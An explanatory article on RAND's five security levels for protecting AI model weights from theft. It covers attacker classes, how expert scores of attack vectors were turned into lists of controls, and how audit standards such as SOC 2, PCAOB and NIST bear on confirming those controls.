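# Security controls and resistance to attackers in RAND's security levels for AI model weights

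## What are RAND's security levels, and which attackers do they name?

RAND's security levels are a five-step scale, from SL1 to SL5, for how well an AI developer protects a model from theft. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that the developer's defences should stop, from hobbyist hackers at SL1 to the most heavily funded operations of the most capable states at SL5. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) set out the scale for RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, in *Securing AI Model Weights* and recommended protections for each level.

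Several AI companies had by then published policies that tie safety requirements, including security, to a model's capabilities. Some named the kinds of attacker a model should be safe from, but the policies did not yet include concrete plans for achieving that security. Officials judging a company's promises therefore had no agreed way to tell how much security its measures provided. Nevo and colleagues offered the levels as a shared language for discussing this.

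The scale covers theft, copying and mimicry of a model's weights. It does not cover sabotage of the model, outages, or misuse by customers through the model's ordinary interface, so a high level does not mean a model is safe in general.

### Model weights and why their theft is hard to undo

Model weights are the numbers that encode what a trained AI model can do. Training on very large collections of data adjusts these numbers until the model performs well. The weights of the largest language models take up terabytes of storage.

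Producing a model's weights costs far more than using them. Nevo and colleagues cite training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting data and research. A thief avoids these costs but still needs the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure the weights fit into. In 2024, the RAND team put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

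Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model without the developer's restrictions and without anyone monitoring its use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on protecting research know-how, says stolen weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". A stolen training method is useful only to someone who also has the computers, data and engineers to apply it.

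Theft of model weights is hard to undo because the thief takes a copy. The developer still has its own weights and may not notice the theft. It cannot switch off a copy that runs on somebody else's machines, and every copy can be copied again. Once the weights are public, there is no longer any point in guarding them. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues counted at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. They cite press reports about a Meta language model that appeared online in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed the leak in January 2024.

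Two things make weights easier to defend. They are large, so a bulk transfer is easier to spot or block than the theft of a short piece of code. And most people who use a model, inside or outside the company, never need to read the full set of weights; they need only the model's answers. But customers expect the model to be online at all hours, so the defender cannot simply lock the weights in a disconnected vault.

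### Some terms

A security control is a technical, physical or organisational measure meant to prevent, detect or limit an attack. Examples include encryption of stored files, a guard at the data centre and a rule about who may approve a transfer. An attack vector is one way of getting closer to the weights. Nevo and colleagues list 38 of them in nine categories. The list goes beyond hacking to include bribery, extortion, eavesdropping, the placement of a spy as a job candidate, armed break-in and military takeover. A vector does not have to reach the weights by itself, and attackers usually combine several into an attack chain, in which each step makes the next one possible.

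A zero-day is a software vulnerability that the vendor has not fixed because it does not yet know about it. An insider is someone, such as an employee, who misuses their legitimate access to the organisation. A red team is a group hired to test a system by attacking it as a real adversary would.

### Five classes of attacking operation

RAND bases its security levels on five classes of attacking operation, which it calls "operational capacity" categories, OC1 to OC5. It describes each class by the people, time, money and starting position that an operation has. The table gives the upper limit of each class as Nevo and colleagues define it.

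| Class and title | People | Time | Budget for the operation | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with some limited professional expertise in security | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No existing infrastructure and no access to the organisation |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal infrastructure for attacks; no access |
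| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced security professionals, or an insider with far fewer resources and less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; for the insider, significant access to sensitive resources |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in cybersecurity, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications |
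| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 |

Nevo and colleagues call each class's title an intuitive example of who might belong to it and state that the written definition supersedes the title. The classes sort operations, and the same group can run operations of very different sizes. Experienced hackers who send completely untargeted attacks to thousands of addresses fall under OC1. A capable criminal group falls under OC2 when it gives a target low priority and under OC3 when it commits ten people and several months. State agencies' operations can likewise fall under OC4 or OC5. RAND estimates that the top cyber-capable nations can each carry out OC4-type operations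 more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers only the handful to which the most capable states give the highest priority. A company that says it can keep out "state actors" therefore doesn't specify whether it means an attacker with $10 million or one with $1 billion.

The definitions are also comparative. An operation is OC3 if it is roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with the stated time and money, or less capable, and does not fit a lower class. This seems to include three people whose tools let them do the work of ten.

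Budgets rise by a factor of ten from OC1 to OC2, a hundred from OC2 to OC3, ten from OC3 to OC4 and a hundred from OC4 to OC5. They cover only spending on the specific operation. A state agency that has spent years collecting zero-days and building listening posts does not pay for them again for each new target, and Nevo and colleagues warn that one more attack costs such an agency much less than developing the means to carry it out did. The tenfold difference in budget between OC3 and OC4 therefore understates the difference in capability, and a criminal group could not easily buy legal cover or the power to intercept communications with the extra $9 million.

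RAND acknowledges that combining money, skill, staff, access and infrastructure into a single scale is a simplification, and insiders are hard to place on it. A senior researcher who decides to steal the weights has little money and may have no talent for hacking, but already has access that an outside group might spend months trying to gain. RAND places insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending robustly against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

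For the two highest classes, RAND's analysis of states mostly assumes a foreign government that tries to copy the weights in secret. A developer faces a harder problem than the scale implies if its own government is prepared to use its powers against companies on its soil.

### Five levels of protection

Each security level takes one of these classes as its opponent. The definitions in Nevo and colleagues describe:

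- SL1 as a system that "can likely thwart amateur attempts" (OC1);
- SL2 as one that "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts", where the attackers make a moderate effort or have no particular target (OC2);
- SL3 as one that "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" (OC3);
- SL4 as one that "can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions" (OC4);
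- SL5 as one that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations", where the attackers are the world's most capable states (OC5).

None of these definitions guarantees that a system will stop an attack. They give no percentage for "likely", and "most", which appears at SL2, SL4 and SL5, leaves room for some operations of the named class to succeed. The definitions also don't specify how many attempts a system must withstand. This could matter a good deal at SL4, because a leading state can mount many such operations in a year, even if it aims only a few at any one developer.

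The definition of SL5 is weaker in form than those of the four lower levels. The lower levels are defined by a prediction of what would happen if the attacker tried, while SL5 is defined by what somebody could reasonably claim would happen. A reasonable claim that a system would stop a thousand specialists working for years could still be wrong. The weaker wording fits RAND's view of the state of the art. In 2024 Nevo and colleagues judged that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and that developers would probably need help from the national security community to get there. They did not think anyone could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard practice.

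These hedges easily get lost in paraphrase. Even the chapter that introduces the levels first gives a shorter version, which describes SL5 simply as a system protected from top-priority operations, and then refers the reader to the full definitions. RAND was still using the full wording in July 2026, when Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduced it. They relabelled the 2024 levels WSL1 to WSL5 (W for weights), without changing their meaning, to distinguish them from a parallel set of levels for research know-how.

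A level also does not guarantee protection against attackers above its own class. SL2, for example, does not address insiders, whom Nevo and colleagues describe as among the biggest risks to a system at that level. A disgruntled engineer could therefore steal the weights of a company that fully meets SL2.

### The definition and the benchmark

People use "SL3" to mean two different things. The first is the outcome in the definition just given, that attackers of the OC3 class who try to steal the weights will probably fail. The second is RAND's benchmark for SL3, a list of controls. Nevo and colleagues drew up the benchmarks in consultation with experts and present each one as a preliminary estimate of the minimum a system would need to meet the level's goals. The lists are cumulative, so the SL3 benchmark includes every control from SL1 and SL2.

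A few entries from the SL3 list show how far apart the two can be.

Authorised staff work with the weights only through a software interface that reduces the risk of illegitimate copying. For instance, a researcher might submit a job and receive the results without being able to open the weights file. An assessor can establish that the interface exists and that staff have no other approved way to access the weights. These checks don't establish whether ten professionals with several months would find an unknown flaw in the interface's code, or whether somebody left a second copy of the weights on a less protected server.

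Sensitive actions involving the weights need the approval of more than one person. This should stop an employee who acts alone. The same procedure does much less against two employees who act together, or against an outsider who has taken over two employees' accounts.

The developer limits how many queries a user can make with the same credentials, which slows attempts to reconstruct the model from its answers. An attacker can try to get around the limit by opening many accounts, so its effectiveness depends on how hard the developer makes it to do so.

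The fourth example is a little different because the word "effective" makes it depend partly on outcomes. RAND recommends placing "effective honeypots", which are decoy systems with no legitimate use, so anyone who touches one is exposed as an intruder. An assessor can quickly count the decoys, but finding out whether they are effective requires seeing how a skilled intruder behaves around them. The SL3 list also includes work by an outside red team, so a developer that satisfies the whole list will have faced some attempted attacks as well as inspections.

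The distinction between definition and benchmark can be unclear even in RAND's own writing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues at one point describe security levels as "bundles of measures sufficient to mitigate threats" from the corresponding attackers. If "sufficient" is part of the definition, nobody can say that a developer has reached a level without knowing that the measures suffice, and completing the list doesn't show that. If the level is just the bundle, a developer reaches it by putting the measures in place, whether or not they suffice against the attacker it names.

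The benchmark is easier to check than the outcome, because an assessor can inspect documents, settings and locked doors, whereas the outcome concerns an attack that may never have taken place. If RAND's estimate of the minimum is about right, a developer that lacks several SL3 controls, and has nothing equivalent in their place, has probably not reached SL3. Developers, customers and regulators would usually like to draw the reverse inference, that a developer with every control on the list has reached SL3. But because the list is a minimum, confirming every control would not by itself establish that ten experienced professionals with $1 million and several months, or a senior researcher with a grudge, would probably fail to get the weights out.

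## How did RAND get from attackers to lists of controls?

RAND (2024) derived its lists of controls in four steps. The team defined the five classes of attacking operation, collected the methods an attacker might use to get closer to the weights, estimated how likely each class was to succeed with each method, and assigned controls to the security levels. The estimates describe attacks on companies with ordinary security. For companies that have the recommended controls, the team relied on the general judgement of the experts it consulted.

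### Experts, attack vectors and scores

The team interviewed 32 experts, though the report's conclusion gives the number as 31. Six were government national security staff who specialised in information security, six were prominent figures in the security industry and two specialised in insider threats. Fourteen worked at frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, and eight of these were senior security staff. The other four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies. More than half of the interviewees therefore knew from the inside how these companies handle weights, but many of them worked for companies that would have to pay for any control on the lists.

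Nevo and colleagues had three grounds for including an attack vector among their 38. The most common was evidence that somebody had used it successfully against a real system. They included some newer vectors, several of them specific to AI, because most of the experts who commented thought them likely to emerge. They also included a few advanced methods with no public evidence of use, because more than one expert testified that states had used them. The report's hundreds of real examples are fairly strong evidence that these attacks work.

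The team then gave each vector a score from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, 190 scores in total. Experts first offered their own estimates. In later rounds the team showed them tentative scores and asked for corrections. It also held workshops where experts could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and the team encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. An expert who did not object to a score may have agreed with it or may not have considered it.

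Some experts answered with ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so Nevo and colleagues published scores that represent a conceptual "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than arithmetic averages. They set aside claims that existing evidence directly contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not carry out an attack its members had already carried out several times.

### From a score to a control

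A score of 1 means an estimated chance of success of up to 20%, 2 means 20–40%, 3 is 40–60%, 4 is 60–80% and 5 is more than 80%. The team placed each control against a particular vector in the lowest security level whose attacker scores above 1 on that vector.

A side-channel attack, for example, picks up information that equipment gives off as it works, such as through its power use, radio emissions or sound. The CIA once studied an Egyptian cipher machine to learn what it gave off, then picked up those signals with microphones in an office below the Egyptian embassy. Many people consider it infeasible to steal a whole model this way, because the weights are large and side channels carry little information. But the key that decrypts the weights is short, and an attacker who obtains it can use it in a larger theft.

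Nevo and colleagues score side-channel attacks 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3, 2 for OC4 and 3 for OC5. OC4 is the first to score above 1, so the first control belongs at SL4. The SL4 benchmark includes protecting the place where the weights are stored against eavesdropping and the simplest attacks on leaked emissions. SL5 adds more advanced measures, such as injecting noise and introducing time delays. The overviews of the SL1, SL2 and SL3 lists contain no control aimed specifically at side channels, so a developer could complete the SL3 list without having one.

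The table applies the rule to this vector and four others.

| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Level at which the rule first calls for a control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff into helping an attack) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
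| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

Across the 38 vectors, the rule first requires a control at SL1 for ten, SL2 for five, SL3 for fourteen, SL4 for eight and SL5 for one. By the scores, the nine vectors at SL4 and SL5 are therefore out of reach for the three lower classes of attacker. The report's text gives the number as eight, and its summary says that about a dozen are likely infeasible for attackers other than states.

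Besides applying the rule, the team considered how controls interact, the need for several lines of defence in case one fails, and other factors that don't belong to any single vector. It worked these in by consulting experts repeatedly, which Nevo and colleagues describe as general engagement with feedback "rather than a strict formulaic process". When the experts' advice conflicted, the team looked for a reasonable compromise.

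Among other things, this adjustment set the number of independent security layers, defences that should each hold even if all the others have failed. In the benchmarks, the number is two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It rises with the attacker's means partly because each zero-day may open another layer, so an attacker with fifty zero-days poses a very different problem from an attacker with two. But the exact numbers don't come from any of the 190 scores.

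### What a score measures

A feasibility score is an estimate of the chance that one operation of a given class, directed at one company, will carry out one kind of attack. Nevo and colleagues gave the experts a set of definitions so that they would all answer the same question, and these definitions make the scores narrower in scope than they look.

The target is an average technology company with only the security mechanisms available everywhere. Nevo and colleagues equate this level of security with the SL1 benchmark. They make an exception for attacks that consist of beating a particular defence. For example, when experts scored the penetration of physical hardware security, they assumed that the target had such security.

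An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get closer to the weights. Running code on a random company device with no useful permissions does not count, but an attack can succeed even if the attacker still needs several more steps to complete the theft. The score of 5 for social engineering by OC3 attackers therefore means they have a chance above 80% of taking a useful step, and their chance of stealing the weights could be much lower.

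Each score also combines three conditions: the target must have the weakness, the attacker must be able to exploit it, and the attacker must be willing to do so given the cost and risk. A low score can therefore reflect reluctance as well as inability. For example, an armed break-in scores only 2 for OC4, although the experts presumably thought a state agency could find armed people.

For each vector, the score describes the member of the class who is best at that attack. OC3 contains both criminal groups and insiders, so one score may describe a group of professional hackers and the next a disgruntled employee. The OC3 column as a whole may therefore not describe any single attacker.

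Finally, each score is for a single attempt. Nevo and colleagues point out that the chance of at least one success is higher when many operations of the same class are likely. Suppose an attack has a 10% chance of success, which corresponds to a score of 1. If ten operations try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Real attempts on the same company would not be fully independent, because the defender may learn from the first and several attackers may fail for the same reason. Still, an attack that the placement rule treats as beyond a class can become a serious risk if enough members of the class try it.

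### No estimate for a company with the full list

A second set of scores, for the same attackers against a company that has every SL3 control, would help show how well the SL3 benchmark works against OC3. The method did not include this second round, and Nevo and colleagues never estimate an attacker's chance of stealing the weights from a system with the full benchmark for its level.

For example, an OC3 operation has an estimated 60–80% chance of making useful progress through bribes at a company with ordinary security. The SL3 benchmark adds a programme to detect insider threats, approval by more than one person for sensitive actions and an interface that makes the weights harder to copy. These controls should reduce the chance, but the report doesn't estimate by how much. They could bring it down to 5%, which would nearly close off that route, or only to 50%.

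The scores describe a company with the benchmark in place only at SL1, because the experts assumed a target with roughly SL1 security. Even then, the scores can't confirm that such a company meets the definition of SL1, which is that the system can likely thwart amateur attempts. The experts gave amateur attackers a 40–60% chance of making useful progress by each of three routes: social engineering, exposed passwords or other credentials, and software that the company has failed to update. These scores are consistent with the definition if most of the partial successes go no further. Nevo and colleagues don't estimate how many go further, and they also state that in most cases vulnerability to a single vector can compromise an organisation's security.

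RAND relied on expert judgement to judge whether completing a list of controls would stop the attacker. The team did not test this by building systems that met the benchmarks and hiring people to attack them. It could not have done so for SL5, because several of the controls on that list did not exist yet.

RAND had good reason to rely on judgement, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An analysis based only on detected attacks would miss these and make states look less capable than they are. People with experience of secret operations can correct for that to some extent. The team also left out a few AI-specific defences because there was little evidence that they work. But the interviews produced numbers only for what attackers can do to an ordinary company, not for how much a particular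 combination of a hundred or so controls would hinder them.

### What RAND does not claim for the lists

RAND describes the benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and says they should inform a security team's decisions without replacing them. Nevo and colleagues expect the lists to need corrections over time and advise organisations to adapt them to their own circumstances.

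According to the report's summary, the benchmarks "roughly achieve" the levels, which suggests that the controls on each list are about enough. But RAND also describes each list as an estimated minimum, which implies that a company may need more. Treating the lists as minimums is the safer basis for an assessment, since nobody has measured how much protection a complete list provides.

The experts scored each attack vector in isolation, so the scores don't capture an attacker's skill in combining several. Nevo and colleagues say that this skill influenced the benchmarks indirectly, through the experts' recommendations. They also assume that some attackers, particularly states, have attack vectors still unknown to security experts, and they cite cases in which a state used a new method for years before anyone else discovered it. The placement rule can't assign controls to these vectors because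 nobody has scored them. General measures such as independent layers and isolated networks may also help against unknown attacks, but it's hard to estimate how much.

Part of the problem with SL5 in 2024 was that the equipment did not exist. Nevo and colleagues recommended developing hardware that would hold the weights and allow their use only through a narrow interface, much as existing security modules hold cryptographic keys. They suggested that the measures needed against the most capable attackers might take around five years to develop and deploy. They avoided controls that would require new research or whose feasibility was unknown, so the SL5 list is a plan for engineering work rather than a configuration that anyone has shown to be secure.

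### How far the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on the lists for SL1 and SL2. They differed over details of the SL3 list. Some wanted slightly higher or lower requirements, and others wanted to add or remove a few controls.

Opinions on SL4 and SL5 differed much more. At one extreme, experts thought that the SL3 benchmark was enough to secure a system against every attacker, including OC5, the most heavily funded state operations. At the other, experts claimed that no system could ever be a significant hurdle to an OC5 operation, which would mean that even completing the SL4 and SL5 lists makes no real difference against one. Nevo and colleagues set their benchmarks between these positions. Compromise is a sensible way to write guidance when experts disagree, but the disagreement still limits how reliably the benchmarks predict which attackers a system can resist.

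The same problem affects individual scores. Side-channel attacks, one of the vectors the experts disagreed about most, score 2 for OC4, so the placement rule puts the first control at SL4. If the experts' views had balanced out at 1 instead, the rule would have put it at SL5, and a score of 2 for OC3 would have moved it down to SL3. The experts also disagreed widely about access to large numbers of zero-days, which scores 2 for OC3 and 4 for OC4. In general, they agreed more about what the three lower classes could do than about the two higher ones.

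Most experts agreed that nobody knew much about attacks specific to AI. In one such attack, model extraction, an attacker works out the weights from the model's answers to many queries. Experts' views of its feasibility ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Researchers had already recovered one component of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access, but this is far less than recovering a whole model.

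Some disputes were about the controls themselves. Several experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company drastically cuts the number of people authorised to access them, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Experts also disagreed about limiting the rate at which data can leave systems with access to the weights. Some considered this an extremely useful defence that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others called it ineffective and very disruptive.

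Many experts independently stressed the need for basic infrastructure that lets a security team see and control what happens on its systems. Many also favoured confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it, although the technology was not ready for this use in mid-2024.

Nevo and colleagues also report that the experts agreed more about which controls belong on a list than about which of them contribute most to security. An assessor who finds that a developer has 90% of the SL3 controls therefore can't tell from the list how serious the missing 10% are.

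### What present and missing controls indicate

RAND nevertheless makes a reasonable case for publishing the lists. Many general security frameworks let each organisation decide what it needs. This suits a company that mainly risks its own money, but companies can reach very different conclusions about what would stop the same attacker. Concrete lists narrow these differences, though a company may concentrate on the list and neglect the particular weaknesses of its own systems.

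Nevo and colleagues propose two uses that fit the evidence. The first is rough calibration. A government that wants protection from OC4 operations can see from the SL4 list that experts expect the developer to isolate weight storage and use specialised hardware, and that staff training and regular software updates alone are not enough. The second is finding weak security. Comparing an organisation with a benchmark can show that it consistently falls short of what experts expect at a level, rather than reaching similar goals in a slightly different way.

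For their 2026 report on research know-how, which they call algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors. They again drew on expert opinion and published literature, along with an analysis of gaps. The experts rated threats involving personnel as highly feasible even for the weakest attackers, because people remember insights and can pass them on in conversation. In the 2024 scores for weights, by contrast, bribery and extortion are both rated 1 for OC1 and OC2.

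The 2026 report also describes its purpose differently. In 2024 the RAND team placed its benchmarks closer to the prescriptive end of security frameworks, though it did not aim to be fully prescriptive. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call the 2026 framework "descriptive" rather than prescriptive, and the report's web page calls it "conditional rather than prescriptive". If an organisation wants to protect a certain insight from a certain class of attacker, or others expect it to, the framework describes the security that would "likely be required". This leaves the choice of what to protect, and from whom, to the organisation.

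The lists are still untested as defences, despite the new wording. As with the estimated minimums for weights, an assessor learns more from finding a requirement unmet than from finding it met.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference can be. Suppose 20 out of 100 developers would withstand an OC3 attack. Of these 20, 18 have the full SL3 list and two protect themselves by other means. Of the 80 that would not, 40 also have the full list.

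- Among the 58 developers with the full list, 18 would withstand the attack, or 31%.
- Among the 42 without it, two would, or about 5%.

Before looking at any controls, an assessor should put a developer's chance of withstanding the attack at 20%. If the assessor then finds every control on the list in place, the estimate rises to 31%, so the developer will still probably fail. If any are missing, it falls to 5%.

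Another reason a gap can outweigh many controls is that an attacker needs only one complete route to the weights, such as a less secure copy left on another server. Nevo and colleagues point out that spending more on defences against hacking does not make up for a lack of defences against bribery or break-ins.

A developer that lacks a listed control may still have reached the level. The two developers in the example who lack part of the list but would still withstand the attack have found substitutes, which RAND allows for. For instance, a company that keeps its weights on a network with no outside connection might have less need of some control meant for connected systems. An assessor who finds a gap should ask what the missing control was meant to prevent and whether something else prevents it. If nothing does, the gap is good evidence that the developer has not reached the level.

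How strongly a complete list suggests that a developer would withstand the attack depends mostly on how many vulnerable developers also complete it. If only four of the 80 vulnerable developers in the example had completed the list, instead of 40, then 18 of the 22 developers with the full list would withstand the attack, and the estimate would rise to 82%. RAND has not estimated the share of vulnerable developers that would complete the list for any of its levels.

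## What does an auditor establish by confirming a control?

The way an assessor confirms each control partly determines how many vulnerable developers appear to have every control on the list. An assessor who accepts a written policy as proof will pass many developers whose weights a criminal group could steal, while one who checks how each control performed over a whole year will pass fewer of them.

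The statement "the developer has this control" can mean any of four things, and each is usually harder to establish than the one before:

- Presence: the control exists at the time the assessor looks.
- Design effectiveness: the control would achieve its purpose if people operated it as intended.
- Operating effectiveness: the control worked as designed, everywhere it should, throughout a stated period.
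- Resistance to attack: people who tried to defeat the control, or the system it belongs to, failed.

For example, the SL3 benchmark requires at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code. RAND adds that nobody should be able to bypass the approval, for instance through a "force submit" function or by editing the files directly. An assessor who sees the two-person rule switched on has established presence. Looking for ways around the rule and finding none supports design effectiveness. Checking that every update in the past year had two genuine approvals supports operating effectiveness. None of these checks shows what would happen if a disgruntled engineer tried to slip a harmful change past a busy colleague.

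| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Policies, interviews, a look at the current settings | The control may not suit its purpose, or someone may have switched it on last week |
| Design effectiveness | System diagrams, source code, a comparison of the settings with the goal | Staff may not follow the design, or equipment may fail |
| Operating effectiveness | Logs from the whole period, samples of cases, the assessor's own repetition of the control | The logs may omit some systems, or the design may underestimate the attacker |
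| Resistance to attack | Attempts by skilled people to defeat the control or the system | A better-equipped attacker, or a luckier one, may succeed |

### Definitions from audit practice

Financial auditors have long distinguished between a control's design and its operation. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States, describes a test of each in *AS 2201*, its standard for auditing a company's controls over financial reporting. To test design effectiveness, the auditor determines whether the controls, "if they are operated as prescribed" by people with the necessary authority and competence, would meet the company's objectives and could effectively prevent or detect errors or fraud large enough to matter in the accounts. To test operating effectiveness, the auditor determines whether the control is operating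 as designed and whether the person performing it has the authority and competence to do so effectively.

The standard doesn't cover the security of AI models, but its definitions are easy to apply there, and the requirement of competence is particularly useful. For example, the SL3 benchmark includes manual monitoring of sensitive interactions with the weights. If the employee who does this monitoring can't tell a normal research job from an attempt to copy the model, the control isn't operating effectively, even if they review every record on time.

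Technology companies often show their customers a SOC 2 report. An accounting firm issues the report under standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, after examining the company's controls against criteria for security and, if the company chooses, for other matters such as confidentiality and availability. There are two types:

- A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether the company has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably, as of one date.
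- A Type 2 report covers a period, often between three months and a year. It adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout that period and lists the auditor's tests and their results.

A SOC 2 Type 2 report can support a claim that controls operated effectively, but a Type 1 report can't. The auditor doesn't have to attack the system to produce a Type 2 report. For both types, the auditor judges whether the controls give reasonable assurance that the company will meet its own commitments to customers and its own requirements for the system. The SOC 2 criteria don't name an attacker, so controls can be suitable for those commitments and still be inadequate against ten experienced professionals with $1 million.

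The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closer to asking about outcomes. When it announced a draft of its guide, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), it wrote that assessments "are not about checklists". It wanted assessors to determine whether controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome.

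The NIST guide has three methods for doing this. *Examine* means to review, inspect, observe, study or analyse documents, mechanisms or activities, and *interview* means to hold discussions with people in the organisation, according to the definitions reproduced in a set of notes on the guide, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems*. NIST defines *test* as exercising something under specified conditions to compare its actual and expected behaviour.

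A test in this sense can be much less demanding than an attack. An assessor who enters a wrong password and sees the system reject it has carried out a test. The assessor chose the condition and knew in advance what should happen, whereas attackers look for conditions that nobody thought to specify. A developer could therefore report that an assessor "tested" its controls even if nobody seriously tried to get past them.

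The SL3 benchmark includes the measures in SP 800-171, a NIST standard for government contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information. NIST's guide to assessing those measures allows varying degrees of rigour and lets the customer set the depth and coverage of the assessment. Two developers can therefore both report an assessment against the same requirements after very different amounts of checking.

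### How strong is each kind of evidence?

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, they are asking people about a control, observing it, inspecting relevant documents, and re-performing it, meaning the auditor independently carries out the control again. An auditor can never conclude that a control is effective just by asking people about it.

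Consider a rule from the SL2 benchmark, that weights may be stored only on servers and never on laptops. An assessor could check it in each of the four ways:

- The assessor asks the head of research, who answers that nobody keeps weights on a laptop. The head of research may believe this and be wrong.
- The assessor watches a researcher work for an afternoon. This shows how one person behaves in front of an assessor.
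- The assessor reads the reports of the company's automatic searches for stray copies. These cover more laptops and more days, but only if the searches work.
- The assessor runs a search independently, after planting a harmless dummy file to see whether the search finds it. This checks the searches themselves.

Even the last check is direct evidence only about the day it takes place. To draw a conclusion about the whole year, the assessor would also need records from the rest of the year or searches on several dates. The PCAOB advises auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that the company can't predict them. Unannounced searches would have the same advantage, since a researcher who knows the date can delete a copy the night before.

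The PCAOB also notes that it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is not operating effectively than to conclude that it is. Finding a copy of the weights on one laptop proves that the rule has failed, but finding none on a hundred laptops doesn't rule out copies on the rest. The same asymmetry applies to RAND's lists as a whole.

The absence of known thefts also does not show that a developer's controls work, because the developer may have attracted no capable attacker or failed to notice one. Similarly, under the PCAOB's standard, the severity of a weakness depends on whether the controls could reasonably fail to prevent or detect an error, not on whether an error has occurred.

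### How the weights can escape an audit

An honest and competent audit can still miss the route a thief would take, often because of where the audit stops, which items the auditor samples, how they treat exceptions, or which facts they accept from management.

#### Scope

A company that commissions a SOC 2 report decides which of its systems the report covers. A developer could get a clean report on the service that answers customers' questions while leaving out the research computers, which hold the same weights. The company can also leave out a supplier, such as the cloud provider that runs its servers, and refer readers to the supplier's own audit. Under the PCAOB's standard, an auditor must withdraw or decline to give an opinion if anyone restricts the scope of the work. This protects readers against obstruction, but it doesn't help them if the research computers were never in the audit's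 scope.

The problem is worse if the developer doesn't know where all its copies are. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, but expected this to become less common. RAND also accepts at SL2 that a company's network may contain several untracked copies. The benchmark requires the company either to prevent copies that break the storage rules or to search for them regularly. An auditor who starts from the developer's list of storage locations will examine only the copies the developer already knows about.

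In what the PCAOB calls a walkthrough, a financial auditor follows one transaction from its origin through the company's systems until it reaches the financial records, asking staff questions along the way. A security assessor could follow a single saved version of a model in the same way, from the training computers to the researchers who evaluate it, the servers that run it for customers and the backups. Each stop would be a place where someone could copy the weights, whether or not the developer had listed it.

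#### Sampling

Auditors rarely check everything. At the "basic" level of coverage, NIST calls for a representative sample of the items being assessed. Suppose a developer has 1,000 servers and the assessor checks 25 at random. If 100 servers lack a required control, the assessor has about a 7% chance of missing all of them. If only one server lacks it, the chance of missing that server is 97.5%.

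Samples therefore work well for finding common failures but are likely to miss rare ones. This is usually acceptable in financial audits, because a rare error in small transactions makes little difference to the total. But an attacker may need only one unprotected server, and with several months can search all 1,000.

Auditors also choose which controls to test. The PCAOB doesn't require them to test redundant controls "unless redundancy is itself a control objective". Redundancy is an objective at SL3, because RAND requires two independent security layers. An assessor who tests only one layer hasn't established that the other would hold if the first failed.

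#### Exceptions

The PCAOB says an auditor can consider a control effective despite some deviations in how it operates. Similarly, a SOC 2 auditor can list failures in a Type 2 report and still give a favourable overall opinion. This makes sense for a control such as invoice approval, because if a manager fails to approve two invoices out of a thousand, the company can find them later and correct its accounts. But the company can't undo the theft of its model weights, so an assessor has to consider what an attacker could have done during each deviation as well as count the deviations.

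Some exceptions are deliberate. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging models and studying how they work internally, give users full access to the weights and so don't fit any of the interfaces it recommends at SL3. If a developer adopts one of those interfaces, its researchers will probably ask for exemptions. If a manager approves and records each exemption, an auditor may find that the approval process worked as designed, even though the exempt researchers could still copy the model.

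#### Management's statements

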